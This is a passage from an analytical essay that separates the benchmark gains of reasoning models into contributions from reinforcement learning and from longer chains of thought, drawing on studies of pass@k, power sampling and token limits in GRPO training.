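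This is correct for the difference we know about, provided the newer data improved short answers or at least did not harm them. The pairing could also be wrong in the other direction, if 3.5 Sonnet had already received some reasoning training. Amodei wrote that RL on chains of thought became a new focus of scaling in 2024, and named Anthropic among the companies that had found it helped greatly with mathematics and coding. If the October 2024 model had some of this training, the proper baseline is lower than 57%. With a baseline of 50%, training would account for 13 points and length's share would fall to 68%. There is no direct evidence that 3.5 Sonnet was trained this way, and Nathan Lambert's *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, in Interconnects, calls 3.7 Sonnet Anthropic's first model explicitly trained to use more tokens for better performance.

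A better base model could also make long reasoning more productive. In that case, the gain might have been smaller than 28 points if Anthropic had given the same reasoning training to 3.5 Sonnet's base. Ord would still be right to count the difference as a gain from length, since 3.7 Sonnet only gets those points by writing more, but they would also be partly due to pretraining.

The mismatch affects Ho and Berg's estimate more than Ord's. They attributed the whole difference between 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet's standard mode to reasoning training, so any gain from the newer data makes their estimate of reasoning training's contribution too high.

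It is also unclear how far either split applies to other companies' models. Anthropic says it optimised its reasoning models somewhat less for competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and two of the three benchmarks are competition mathematics. A company that trained its models more on such problems might see a larger gain at fixed length.

### Gains that cost money at every use

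Ord takes the training-first path through the four scores, which credits the whole interaction to length. A good reason to choose this path is that customers pay for the tokens at every use. Anthropic charged the same for both models, $15 per million output tokens, including thinking tokens. At that price, an answer of 1,000 tokens costs 1.5 cents and one of 30,000 tokens costs 45 cents. A customer who has 3.7 Sonnet but won't pay for more tokens than 3.5 Sonnet used gives up 28 of the 34 points on MATH. This calculation doesn't require knowing how 3.5 Sonnet would do with long answers, because the customer isn't considering buying long answers from that model.

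Ord also accepts that RL made the long answers useful, writing that it teaches the model "how to productively use reasoning chains up to 30 times as long". But Ord argues that most of the benefit comes only when someone pays for those chains. On this view, Ho and Berg's treatment of the standard mode is hard to defend, because that mode's answers cost two to three times as much as 3.5 Sonnet's.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes the wider conclusion that recent progress depends on spending ever more per task. It argues that models now use more tokens partly because they complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. On this view, the worrying trend is growth in cost relative to what a human would charge. The charts use made-up data, so the piece proposes a way to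 measure the trend but does not measure it. Its author guesses that most of the progress in 2025 was of the benign kind, in which models use more compute because the tasks are larger.

The objection is weaker for Ord's three benchmarks, where the problems stayed the same. If a model writes 30 times as much on the same problem, its cost relative to a human's also rises 30-fold. But the model can still cost less than a human. Students taking a Mock AIME get three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. At $30 an hour, that comes to $6 a problem, compared with 45 cents for 30,000 tokens. The cost of 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning could rise another 13-fold before it matched the student's.

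Ord's analysis left open a question that matters for forecasting, which is whether more RL would mainly raise the trend line or mainly let models move further along it. The older model's short answers and a single line for 3.7 Sonnet aren't enough to tell. Ord later returned to the question with OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5.

### The score that nobody measured

To work out how much of the gain comes from longer reasoning, rather than what a customer has to pay for, we also need 3.5 Sonnet's score with long reasoning, which neither Ord nor Ho and Berg had. On MATH, that score would have to be 85% for Ord's split to be the same whether reinforcement learning or length is counted first. The extra tokens would then add 28 points to each model's score, with no interaction between reinforcement learning and length.

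At the other extreme, the extra tokens might leave 3.5 Sonnet at 57%. Counting length first would then credit all 34 points to training. Averaging the two orders would give training 20 points and length 14.

The average splits the credit evenly between training and length if 3.5 Sonnet would score 63% with long reasoning, the same as 3.7 Sonnet's estimated score with short answers. If it would score lower, training gets the larger share. The threshold is 64% on GPQA Diamond and 12% on Mock AIME. If 3.5 Sonnet could not solve more than about five of the 45 Mock AIME problems with about 30 times as many tokens, training would deserve at least half the credit on that benchmark, where Ord gave length 92%.

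Anthropic did publish one comparison of how the same two models' scores change as they are allowed more steps. The test was OSWorld, where a model operates a virtual computer. Anthropic reports that the two started with about the same score and both improved with more steps, but 3.7 Sonnet improved faster. That is a positive interaction in percentage points. It may not carry over to mathematics, because steps on a computer are not tokens of reasoning and Anthropic had also trained 3.7 Sonnet for this kind of work. If it does carry over, 3.5 Sonnet's missing MATH score is between 57% and 85%, so it could fall on either side of the 63% at which the credit divides evenly.

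## Giving more tokens to models without reasoning training

Few studies of reasoning models report how well the starting model does with a large token budget, so this score is missing for most models, not just 3.5 Sonnet. A commenter on another of Ord's essays raised the issue in a thought experiment about Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* had estimated from OpenAI's charts that 10,000 times as much RL computation improves benchmark scores about as much as 100 times as much computation per answer. The commenter guessed that Grok 4 had received at least 10,000 times as much RL as its purely pretrained version, and asked whether xAI could get the same performance by letting the pretrained version run 100 times longer, or 10 times longer in each of 10 parallel attempts.

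Strictly speaking, Ord's exchange rate doesn't apply here, because it is based on comparing models that have all had some RL, such as o1 and o3. The pretrained Grok 4 had none, so the finished model's RL can't be expressed as a multiple of it. The commenter thought that even a little RL raises the level at which extra tokens stop helping. Ord replied, as in the analysis of Claude, that most of RL's benefit comes from making longer chains of thought useful. They then disagreed mainly about money. Ord doubted that people who pay about a dollar a day for AI would pay many times more, while the commenter expected models that complete longer tasks to be worth the higher price.

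So both expect long answers to help the starting model little and the trained model a lot, which is a large interaction between training and answer length. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) similarly argues that RL lets a model do some tasks it could not do before with any amount of computation per answer, largely because it can now use longer outputs. Anyone can test this on small open models, whose starting versions are public, and the results differ by kind of problem.

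### Repeated attempts

The easiest way to use more tokens on a problem is to let the model try it several times. Researchers score this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RL on mathematics problems. Both versions got the same prompt and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

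The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The same thing happened with two models that other groups had trained to do well on AIME 2024, even though RL had given them a lead of nearly 30 points on the first attempt.

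A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the starting model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on a test, while the trained model always solves the same 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 60% and the starting model 5%. After k attempts, the starting model has solved a share 1 − 0.95^k of the problems, which passes the trained model's constant 60% at the 18th attempt and reaches 99.9% by the 128th.

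Real models are less extreme, but Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model. After RL, there were more problems that it solved on nearly every attempt, but also more that it never solved. In another run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. This is partly because the trained model's answers are more alike. When Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of its sampling to match the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's.

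If we treat the number of attempts as the budget, training here helps at a small budget and hurts at a large one, so no change of scale can remove the interaction between training and budget.

Some of the starting models' success could come from lucky guesses, where wrong reasoning reaches the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

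Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones. They also found that the trained model's answers were about as predictable to the starting model as the starting model's own more typical answers. They tested this on only two AIME problems, so the pass@k curves are better evidence.

### Why many short attempts are not one long attempt

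A pass@128 score measures whether the starting model solves a problem in at least one of 128 separate attempts, not how well it would do with 128 times as many tokens in one answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models in these studies, writes about 600 tokens per MATH-500 problem, so 128 attempts total about 77,000 tokens. But the attempts are independent, so the model can't use a lemma from its third attempt in its fourth, and no number of 600-token answers will solve a problem whose shortest solution takes 5,000 tokens.

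If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, an attempt without corrections succeeds with probability 1/1,024. The model would therefore need 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 written steps, to produce one correct solution. If it could check each step and redo it until it was right, it would need two tries per step on average, or 20 written steps in total, plus the checking.

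The saving depends entirely on the model's ability to recognise wrong steps. Without it, the model does no better in a long answer than in a short one. With pass@k, the experimenter does the checking by comparing every attempt with the correct answer. A user who doesn't know the answer has to pick one attempt or take a vote, and a vote fails if some wrong answer is more common than the right one. In the made-up case above, the starting model gives the right answer only 5% of the time, so most votes would probably fail even though its pass@128 is nearly perfect.

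Separate attempts do have one advantage over a single long answer. A model that misreads the question at the start may carry the mistake through the rest of the answer, but it may read the question correctly in a new attempt.

Repeated sampling can also produce a long answer that the model rarely writes. Yue and colleagues drew 2,048 samples from a starting model on the hardest AIME problems and picked out correct solutions by hand. These tended to be long and to include passages where the model reconsidered its work. This resembles the toy task of Tsilivis and colleagues, where the model wrote long solutions from the start, but rarely. In such a case, the extra attempts are needed to find the long answer, and RL removes most of that need by making the long answer common.

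### Using the model's own probabilities

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found a way to use extra computation on a starting model without an outside checker. A language model assigns each possible answer a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities. Karan and Du raise each whole answer's probability to the fourth power and rescale them to add up to one. An answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. If RL mainly concentrates a model on answers that it already found likely, this method should have a similar effect without training.

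A more familiar method, low-temperature sampling, applies the same power to each token as the model writes it, which can give very different results. Suppose a solution has two possible openings. Opening A has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation. Opening B has a probability of 0.6, divided equally among three continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.2. Low-temperature sampling compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ and chooses B 84% of the time. Sampling by whole answers compares 0.4⁴ with three times 0.2⁴ and chooses A 84% of the time. Sampling by whole answers therefore favours an opening that leads to one very probable answer over an opening that leads to several less probable ones.

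Computing the rescaled probabilities exactly would require going through every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version by a rule that favours the more probable one. It does this ten times before adding the next block. Here are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with those of the same model after GRPO training on MATH problems:

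| | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Starting model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Starting model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling closes most of the gap on MATH-500, but lowering the temperature alone would get most of its gain over ordinary sampling, adding 19.4 points with no extra tokens. The repeated rewriting adds another 5.8 points.

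The starting model outscores the GRPO-trained model on HumanEval, but the GRPO run had trained only on mathematics. The study's largest margin, 73.2% to 13.4%, is on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. In that case, GRPO had lowered the model's own score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

With power sampling, the starting model's final answers on MATH-500 averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 under ordinary sampling and 671 after GRPO. These are all short chains of thought, and GRPO raised the score with hardly any lengthening. But power sampling discards most of what it generates. Karan and Du estimate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as it keeps, or about 6,000 per problem. The starting model therefore used a large amount of computation to choose better short answers.

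That amount of computation isn't fixed either. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a different way to sample from the same distribution that gets comparable accuracy and runs 7 to 40 times faster. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute the original method's wasted computation to rewriting at random positions. The sharpened probabilities differ from the model's ordinary ones mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain about the next token, so their sampler concentrates computation there. Each improvement in sampling would therefore change the starting model's accuracy at a given amount of computation, even though the model stays the same.

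Power sampling does less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly less than always taking the most probable token (11.1%). On the 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for taking the most probable token. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is very predictable, so a method that favors probable text may well favor repetition.

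These tests also provide little evidence about RL that produces very long chains. Karan and Du capped answers at 3,072 tokens, and their trained model's answers were about as short as the starting model's. Power sampling nearly matches RL that makes a model choose better among short solutions, but the AIME results give reason to doubt that it could also match RL that teaches a model to work for 20,000 tokens.

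### Problems beyond the starting model's reach

The benchmarks that Yue and colleagues used contain many mathematics and programming problems of kinds that are common in pretraining data. If the starting model has seen many similar problems, it isn't surprising that it can solve them in 128 tries. To find out what happens with less familiar problems, researchers need to know what the model saw in pretraining, and companies rarely publish that.

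Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, got around this by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems. A program generated each problem from a chain of arithmetic operations and worded it as a story, for example about animals in a zoo. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges, from 7–10 operations up to 17–20, and tested the resulting models at every difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

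On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved accuracy on one attempt but never improved pass@128, whichever problems it trained on. This agrees with Yue and colleagues. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided that the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond the pretraining range. The starting model could solve some of these in 128 attempts. After RL on them, the model also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, almost none of which the starting model could solve.

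RL on problems that were too easy or too hard did not similarly expand the range of problems the model could solve, probably because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong.

A second experiment tested how much pretraining on one kind of story is needed for RL to work on it. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one kind of story, plus a small share of two-operation problems in another kind. The RL data contained both kinds equally, at all lengths. RL failed to teach the model to solve problems of the second kind when they made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but at 1% it worked even for problems with 20 operations.

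Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides of the dispute, because each had tested a different range of difficulty. They make a good case for their own models, but extending it to Qwen or Grok requires guessing which problems are familiar to those models. Pass@128 also can't distinguish a problem the model can never solve from one it solves once in 100,000 attempts, so "new ability" here means ability that the starting model shows too rarely for 128 samples to find.

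A problem with 18 operations also takes more text to solve than any in the pretraining range, so this finding is partly about length. The starting model was allowed to write the longer solution but couldn't get all the steps right.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, measured that failure directly in Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions. They joined GSM8K problems so that each answer became a number in the next question. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings set the price of a wallet, and the money still needed to buy the wallet becomes the number of pages in a letter.

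The model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of two-problem chains (0.828²) and 39% of five-problem chains (0.828⁵). It solved only 35.1% of the two-problem chains and 3.6% of the five-problem chains. Errors on the individual problems therefore leave much of the loss unexplained, and Motwani and colleagues attribute the rest to weakness in skills such as keeping track of intermediate results.

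They then trained the model with RL on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five, rewarding only the final answer. Accuracy rose to 58.5% on two-problem chains and 9.8% on five-problem chains. Ordinary RL on single problems raised the two-problem score only to 39.4% and didn't help with longer chains. Training on five-problem chains from the start didn't help either, because the model succeeded too rarely to learn from them. Motwani and colleagues report that their model kept its lead when they allowed up to 128 attempts. Ordinary RL had failed this test in the study by Yue and colleagues.

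The answer to the question about Grok 4 therefore probably depends on the problem. On familiar problems, the pretrained version might well match the finished model if it had 100 attempts and someone to pick out the right answer. On problems that require it to carry results through a longer chain of steps than it can manage, 100 times the tokens would mostly produce more failures. A benchmark score averages over both kinds of problem, so the size of the interaction depends on their mix as well as on the models.

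### Getting a pretrained model to use its tokens

A pretrained model continues text, so its output on a mathematics problem can be long without containing a long solution. The model may answer in 300 tokens and then write another exam question, or repeat one line until it reaches the limit. Raising its budget from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens has no effect if it stops after 600. An experimenter can measure a starting model's accuracy with a large budget, but the result depends heavily on how they get the model to use the tokens.

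The prompt also matters, as Liu and colleagues' experiment with templates showed. Researchers usually give a pretrained model a few worked examples to show it what an answer looks like. Yue and colleagues left these out so that both models would get the same prompt, and the starting models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. This probably exaggerates the benefit of RL on a single attempt. It also makes the starting models' recovery over many attempts more impressive, because the prompt suited them badly.

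In Karan and Du's results, the measured gain from training depends heavily on the baseline. On MATH-500, the GRPO-trained model is 28.9 points ahead of the starting model with ordinary sampling, 9.5 ahead of it at low temperature and 3.7 ahead of it with power sampling. Any of these figures is a defensible measure of what training added. The 3.7-point gap compares the trained model's single pass with a method that generates about nine times as many tokens, so it is useful for judging whether extra computation can replace training, but it doesn't measure the gain at a fixed budget. For that we would also need the trained model's score with power sampling, which the study doesn't include.

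The starting model's score is only a lower bound on what it can do, because a better method might raise it. Every estimate of what training adds at a large token budget is therefore provisional. Better methods for the starting model will tend to lower the estimate, unless they help the trained model as much.

An experimenter can also give a model only so much help before it stops being untrained in any useful sense. Karan and Du chose the fourth power after trying several values, and they show the comparison on MATH-500 itself. This is a very mild form of fitting, and accuracy was fairly stable for any power above two. Worked examples in the prompt supply more information. Fine-tuning on a thousand long solutions supplies even more, and it does produce long reasoning, but it does so by training the model.

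## Reinforcement learning under a fixed token limit

A starting model that already reasons at length will use a large token budget without further training, so its score with long answers is easy to measure. Zavidnyi and colleagues worked with three such models, Qwen3.5-4B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. Their study therefore has all four scores needed to divide the gain between RL and longer reasoning. But the baseline already includes the effects of the earlier training that made these models reason, so the study measures only what further RL adds, not the whole contribution of RL.

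Each run used GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition-style mathematics problems, for up to 300 steps. During training, Qwen could write at most 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per answer, and the two other models 1,000 or 2,000. An answer still unfinished at the limit scored zero. The researchers then tested the models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 with a range of budgets, going up to 64,000 tokens for Qwen. These are Qwen's scores, averaged over three training runs for each limit:

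| Budget in testing | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.1% | 7.8% | 38.9% | 65.6% | 78.3% |
| After RL with a 4,000-token limit | 35.9% | 44.3% | 47.6% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| After RL with an 8,000-token limit | 24.3% | 50.2% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.7% |

Both trained models are far ahead of the starting model at small budgets, but the starting model overtakes them between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The same crossover appeared in all 18 runs, which covered three models, two token limits and three random seeds. With 16,000 tokens, training lowered Gemma's score from 41.1% to 16.3% or 20.6%, depending on the limit, and Nemotron's from 59.4% to 34.1% or 46.3%. The crossover also appeared when Qwen trained on 104 kinds of computer-generated puzzles instead of mathematics. On AIME, the puzzle-trained Qwen was 31 points ahead of the starting model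 at 4,000 tokens and 25 points behind at 64,000.

When the models are allowed more tokens than the training limit, the trained model's response length and accuracy soon level off, while the starting model's keep rising. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this effect budget internalization.

### Dividing a gain that changes sign

For a second set of experiments, the researchers sampled 16 answers per AIME problem instead of three, which gives more precise scores for one Qwen run with the 8,000-token limit:

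| | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Trained model | 50.4% | 56.5% |

Accuracy rises by 47.3 points from the top left to the bottom right. If we count training first, it adds 41.2 points and the larger budget adds 6.1. If we count the larger budget first, it adds 69.6 points and training then lowers accuracy by 22.3. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, gives training about 9.5 points and length about 37.9.

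The positive credit for training is no use to someone limited to 64,000 tokens, who would lose 22 points by switching to the trained model. No change of scale can make the effects of training and longer reasoning additive, because training helps at one token limit and hurts at the other. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the reversal, since the two models' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap at either limit.

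The average also depends on which large budget we choose. The trained model scores 56.5% at 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, so the total gain from the top left cell is 47.3 points at all three budgets. But the starting model improves over that range, so training's Shapley credit falls from 31.8 points at 16,000 tokens to 16.2 at 32,000 and 9.5 at 64,000. Its share of the total gain drops from two thirds to one fifth.

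### Unfinished answers

With an 8,000-token limit, the starting model ran out of tokens on 95% of AIME problems, so much of the gain at that limit could come from learning to finish in time. Budget forcing allows a rough check because it makes the starting model answer when it reaches the limit. The next table compares the starting model at about 4,000 tokens, with and without forcing, to the model trained with a 4,000-token limit.

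| | Starting model | Starting model, forced to answer | Trained model | Share of the gap closed by forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.6% | 9.4% | 35.9% | 25% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.3% | 19.8% | 31.1% | 56% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.0% | 60.3% | 67.2% | 89% |

On GPQA Diamond, forcing recovers 56 of the 63 points, so most of the apparent gain there comes from learning to stop and answer. On AIME, three quarters of the gap remains after forcing, so RL must also have improved how the model uses its 4,000 tokens. But forcing can itself lower scores. It lowered Gemma's GPQA score by 3 points at 4,000 tokens, even though Gemma nearly always finishes within that budget.

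The reversal on AIME remains after the correction. With forced answers, the starting model scores 21.7% at 8,000 tokens and 79.4% at 64,000. The models trained with the 8,000-token limit average 50.2% and 53.7%, so training still adds 28.5 points at the smaller limit and lowers the score by 25.7 at the larger one. Training's Shapley credit falls to 1.4 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to training, because the trained models ran out of tokens on about a third of the problems at the 8,000-token limit and got no forced answers.

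Unfinished answers can also hide a loss of accuracy from training. On LiveCodeBench with 64,000 tokens, the model trained with the 8,000-token limit scores 43.4% and the starting model 44.4%, while training cuts the average answer from 38,300 tokens to 8,300. But the starting model leaves 45% of its answers unfinished at that budget. When forced to answer, it scores 54.3%, about 11 points more than the trained model. The short limit works better on GPQA, where the starting model finishes all its answers with 64,000 tokens and the trained model comes within about 2 points of it using 4,600 tokens instead of 11,200.

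The bias can also work against RL. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers it sampled earlier. The GRPO models wrote longer answers, so they hit the 4,352-token cap more often. Even when the paper counted every unfinished GRPO answer as wrong and every unfinished answer from the other method as right, GRPO scored 6.0 to 7.8 points higher. On problems unlike the training data, the cap cut off 20 to 55% of GRPO's answers, and the paper draws no conclusion from those scores. This worst-case count is a good test for any comparison at matched budgets, but it only works when few answers are unfinished, and for Qwen's starting model at 8,000 tokens it would allow almost any score.

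### Making the trained model continue

A different problem with the scores at 64,000 tokens is that the models trained with the 8,000-token limit used less than a quarter as many tokens on AIME as the starting model. Training looks much better if we compare by tokens used. The starting model scored 38.9% when it used an average of 14,200 tokens, while the trained models scored 53.7% with fewer than half as many. The curves don't show how a trained model would score if it wrote as much as the starting model.

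Zavidnyi and colleagues tried to make the model trained with the 4,000-token limit reason for longer by using the "Wait" form of budget forcing up to four times per problem. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, accuracy didn't change on AIME and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. They conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning rather than merely teaching it to stop early.

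The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The four insertions added only about 2,600 tokens per AIME problem, so the model still wrote less than a third as much as the starting model. The loops that Muennighoff and colleagues ran into also suggest that appending "Wait" may be a poor way to get useful work out of a model. The test does show that a user can't recover the lost 30 points by this simple method.

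Training models with the token limit stated in every prompt also shortened their answers to prompts that didn't state one. In separate runs, the researchers trained models this way, then tested them with and without the statement. Without it, the model trained at 4,000 tokens averaged only 5,600 tokens and scored 52.2%, compared with 76.1% for the starting model. With it, the model averaged 2,500 tokens and scored 38.3%. When the training limit was 16,000 tokens, the score fell less, to 65.0% without the statement.

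### Why a limit shortens answers

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem. Three finish within the token limit, and two of those are right. The other five are cut off but would have been right with more tokens. Without a limit, seven of the eight answers score 1, and GRPO's formula gives each right answer an advantage of +0.38. With the limit, only the two short right answers score 1. Each gets an advantage of +1.73, while each of the five long answers gets −0.58, so GRPO makes long answers that would have been right less likely. The same selection effect lengthened R1-Zero's answers, but here it favors shorter ones because answers that exceed the limit can't score as correct.

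Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, took correct answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had produced under an 8,000-token limit and cut them off at 4,000 tokens. About 29% then failed the automatic check, and most of those had lost only the final answer or the last few steps. Training the model using plain GRPO with a 4,000-token limit, and no reward for brevity, shortened its average answer on mathematics from 5,118 tokens to 3,775. At the best point of the run, accuracy was about the same as before training (53.6%, against 52.4%), but it became unstable and declined as training went on. The tests allowed at most 8,000 tokens, so they couldn't have detected a loss of accuracy at larger budgets.

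To find out which part of training causes the loss, Zavidnyi and colleagues changed one thing at a time in the Qwen run with the 8,000-token limit. All the scores are for AIME:

| Training | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard GRPO on DeepScaleR | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | 43.3% | 54.6% |
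| Unfinished answers ignored | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Extra penalty close to the limit | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Forced answer at the limit | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| No averaging over each answer's length | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| Weak KL penalty | 47.1% | 56.2% |
| Strong KL penalty | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| Imitation of naturally short answers | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Imitation of artificially shortened answers | 18.5% | 40.4% |

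The results depend heavily on the choice of training problems. Before training, 24% of Qwen's answers to GSM8K problems ran past 8,000 tokens, compared with 79% for DeepScaleR and 99% for Nemotron-RL-Math-v2. Training on GSM8K hurt performance at 64,000 tokens the least, but Qwen also learned the least from it, perhaps because it could already solve 92% of the problems.

Ignoring unfinished answers removes the penalty on them, but most of the accuracy loss remains. This makes sense because an unfinished answer still can't earn a reward, so GRPO reinforces only answers short enough to fit. Forcing an answer at the limit lets long chains of thought earn a reward, so training puts little pressure on the model to shorten them. The model trained this way kept nearly all of its accuracy at 64,000 tokens but gained nothing at 8,000. It was tested without forcing, so the test would have missed any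 improvement in the answers it gives when interrupted. Still, the result suggests that standard GRPO's gain at 8,000 tokens depends heavily on the pressure to finish within the limit.

A KL penalty discourages the model from moving its token probabilities far from the starting model's. The strong penalty preserved much more accuracy at the large token budget but lost nearly half of the gain at the small one. Removing the average over each answer's length, which Liu and colleagues had found to distort GRPO, made almost no difference.

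The two imitation runs used no RL. Both trained the model on its own correct reasoning, limited to about 4,000 tokens. In one run, the model had finished within the limit without intervention. In the other, its reasoning would have run longer, but the researchers cut it off, forced an answer and kept the text if the answer was right. Training on the naturally short reasoning did not lower the model's score at 64,000 tokens, but training on the cut-off reasoning lowered it by 38 points. A model can therefore lose its ability to benefit from more tokens without any RL, if it learns from reasoning that was cut off before it was finished. The four-cell arithmetic counts the 22-point loss as an effect of RL training because that was the treatment, but the token limit looks like a better explanation than the algorithm.

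None of the variants both achieves the full gain at 8,000 tokens and matches the starting model's score at 64,000. That doesn't prove no method could do both, and each variant comes from a single training run. The models are small, all the RL runs used GRPO or a closely related algorithm, and the runs were short. At 256 answers per step, 300 steps produce 76,800 answers, about 1.5% as many as R1-Zero's run.

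### Limits that did not become ceilings

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on easy mathematics problems with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The model trained with the 4,000-token limit scored best at 4,000 tokens but, much like the runs above, gained nothing when its budget rose from 8,000 to 32,000. The model trained with the 8,000-token limit kept improving beyond its limit, and at 16,000 tokens it beat the model trained with the 16,000-token limit. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of running RL on very long answers.

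They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, first on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with a limit of 16,000. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 35.5% to 43.8%, and it kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice the largest training limit. This model could also reason before the run, so further RL under a limit doesn't have to lower accuracy at large budgets.

Setlur and colleagues attribute the lengthening to how GRPO treats wrong answers. A wrong answer that finishes within the limit contains an end token, and GRPO makes that token less likely at that point. The model then tends to continue, often with another check. An answer that hits the limit has no end token, so it can't have this effect. If this explanation is right, training should lengthen answers when most failures come from stopping too early and shorten them when most come from hitting the limit.

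Reasoning past the token limit used in training helps only if the model is better at checking answers than at finding them. Checking is easy in Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model trained on it with a limit of 1,000 tokens or less kept improving when given 8 to 16 times as many. The same model rarely checked its work in multiplication, and extra tokens raised its accuracy there by at most 2% until the researchers taught it to check.

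Setlur and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest token limit at which doubling the budget would multiply the current model's accuracy by no more than about 1.2. On AIME, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rises by a factor of 3.7 from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, 1.9 from 16,000 to 32,000, and 1.2 from 32,000 to 64,000. Applied roughly to these scores, the rule would give a limit of around 32,000 tokens, four times the larger of the two limits that Zavidnyi and colleagues used.

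Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) reach a similar recommendation from theory in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They divide the token limit by the average number of tokens the starting model needs to reach its first correct solution. In their experiments, RL was most efficient when this ratio was between 1.5 and 2. Qwen's median answer on DeepScaleR was 19,056 tokens long, so a limit of 8,000 was clearly tight. We can't calculate the ratio from that median, because a model may reach the solution well before it stops writing. Zavidnyi and colleagues deliberately chose tight limits, so their losses are probably larger than in a typical run.

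A model trained under a tight token limit can still write longer responses after training. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on three problems at once, with 8,000 tokens for all three and credit for each correct answer completed before the cutoff. When later given single problems, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 11,914 tokens, and its average accuracy over nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 75.3% to 77.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.7%. Partial credit may explain these results, since a response that ran out of room could still earn a reward, but the study didn't test this separately.

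### Longer limits during training

The largest study of the training limit is Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with limits of about 14,000 and 32,000 tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to its accuracy on held-out problems:

accuracy = *R* + (*A* − *R*) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*B*)

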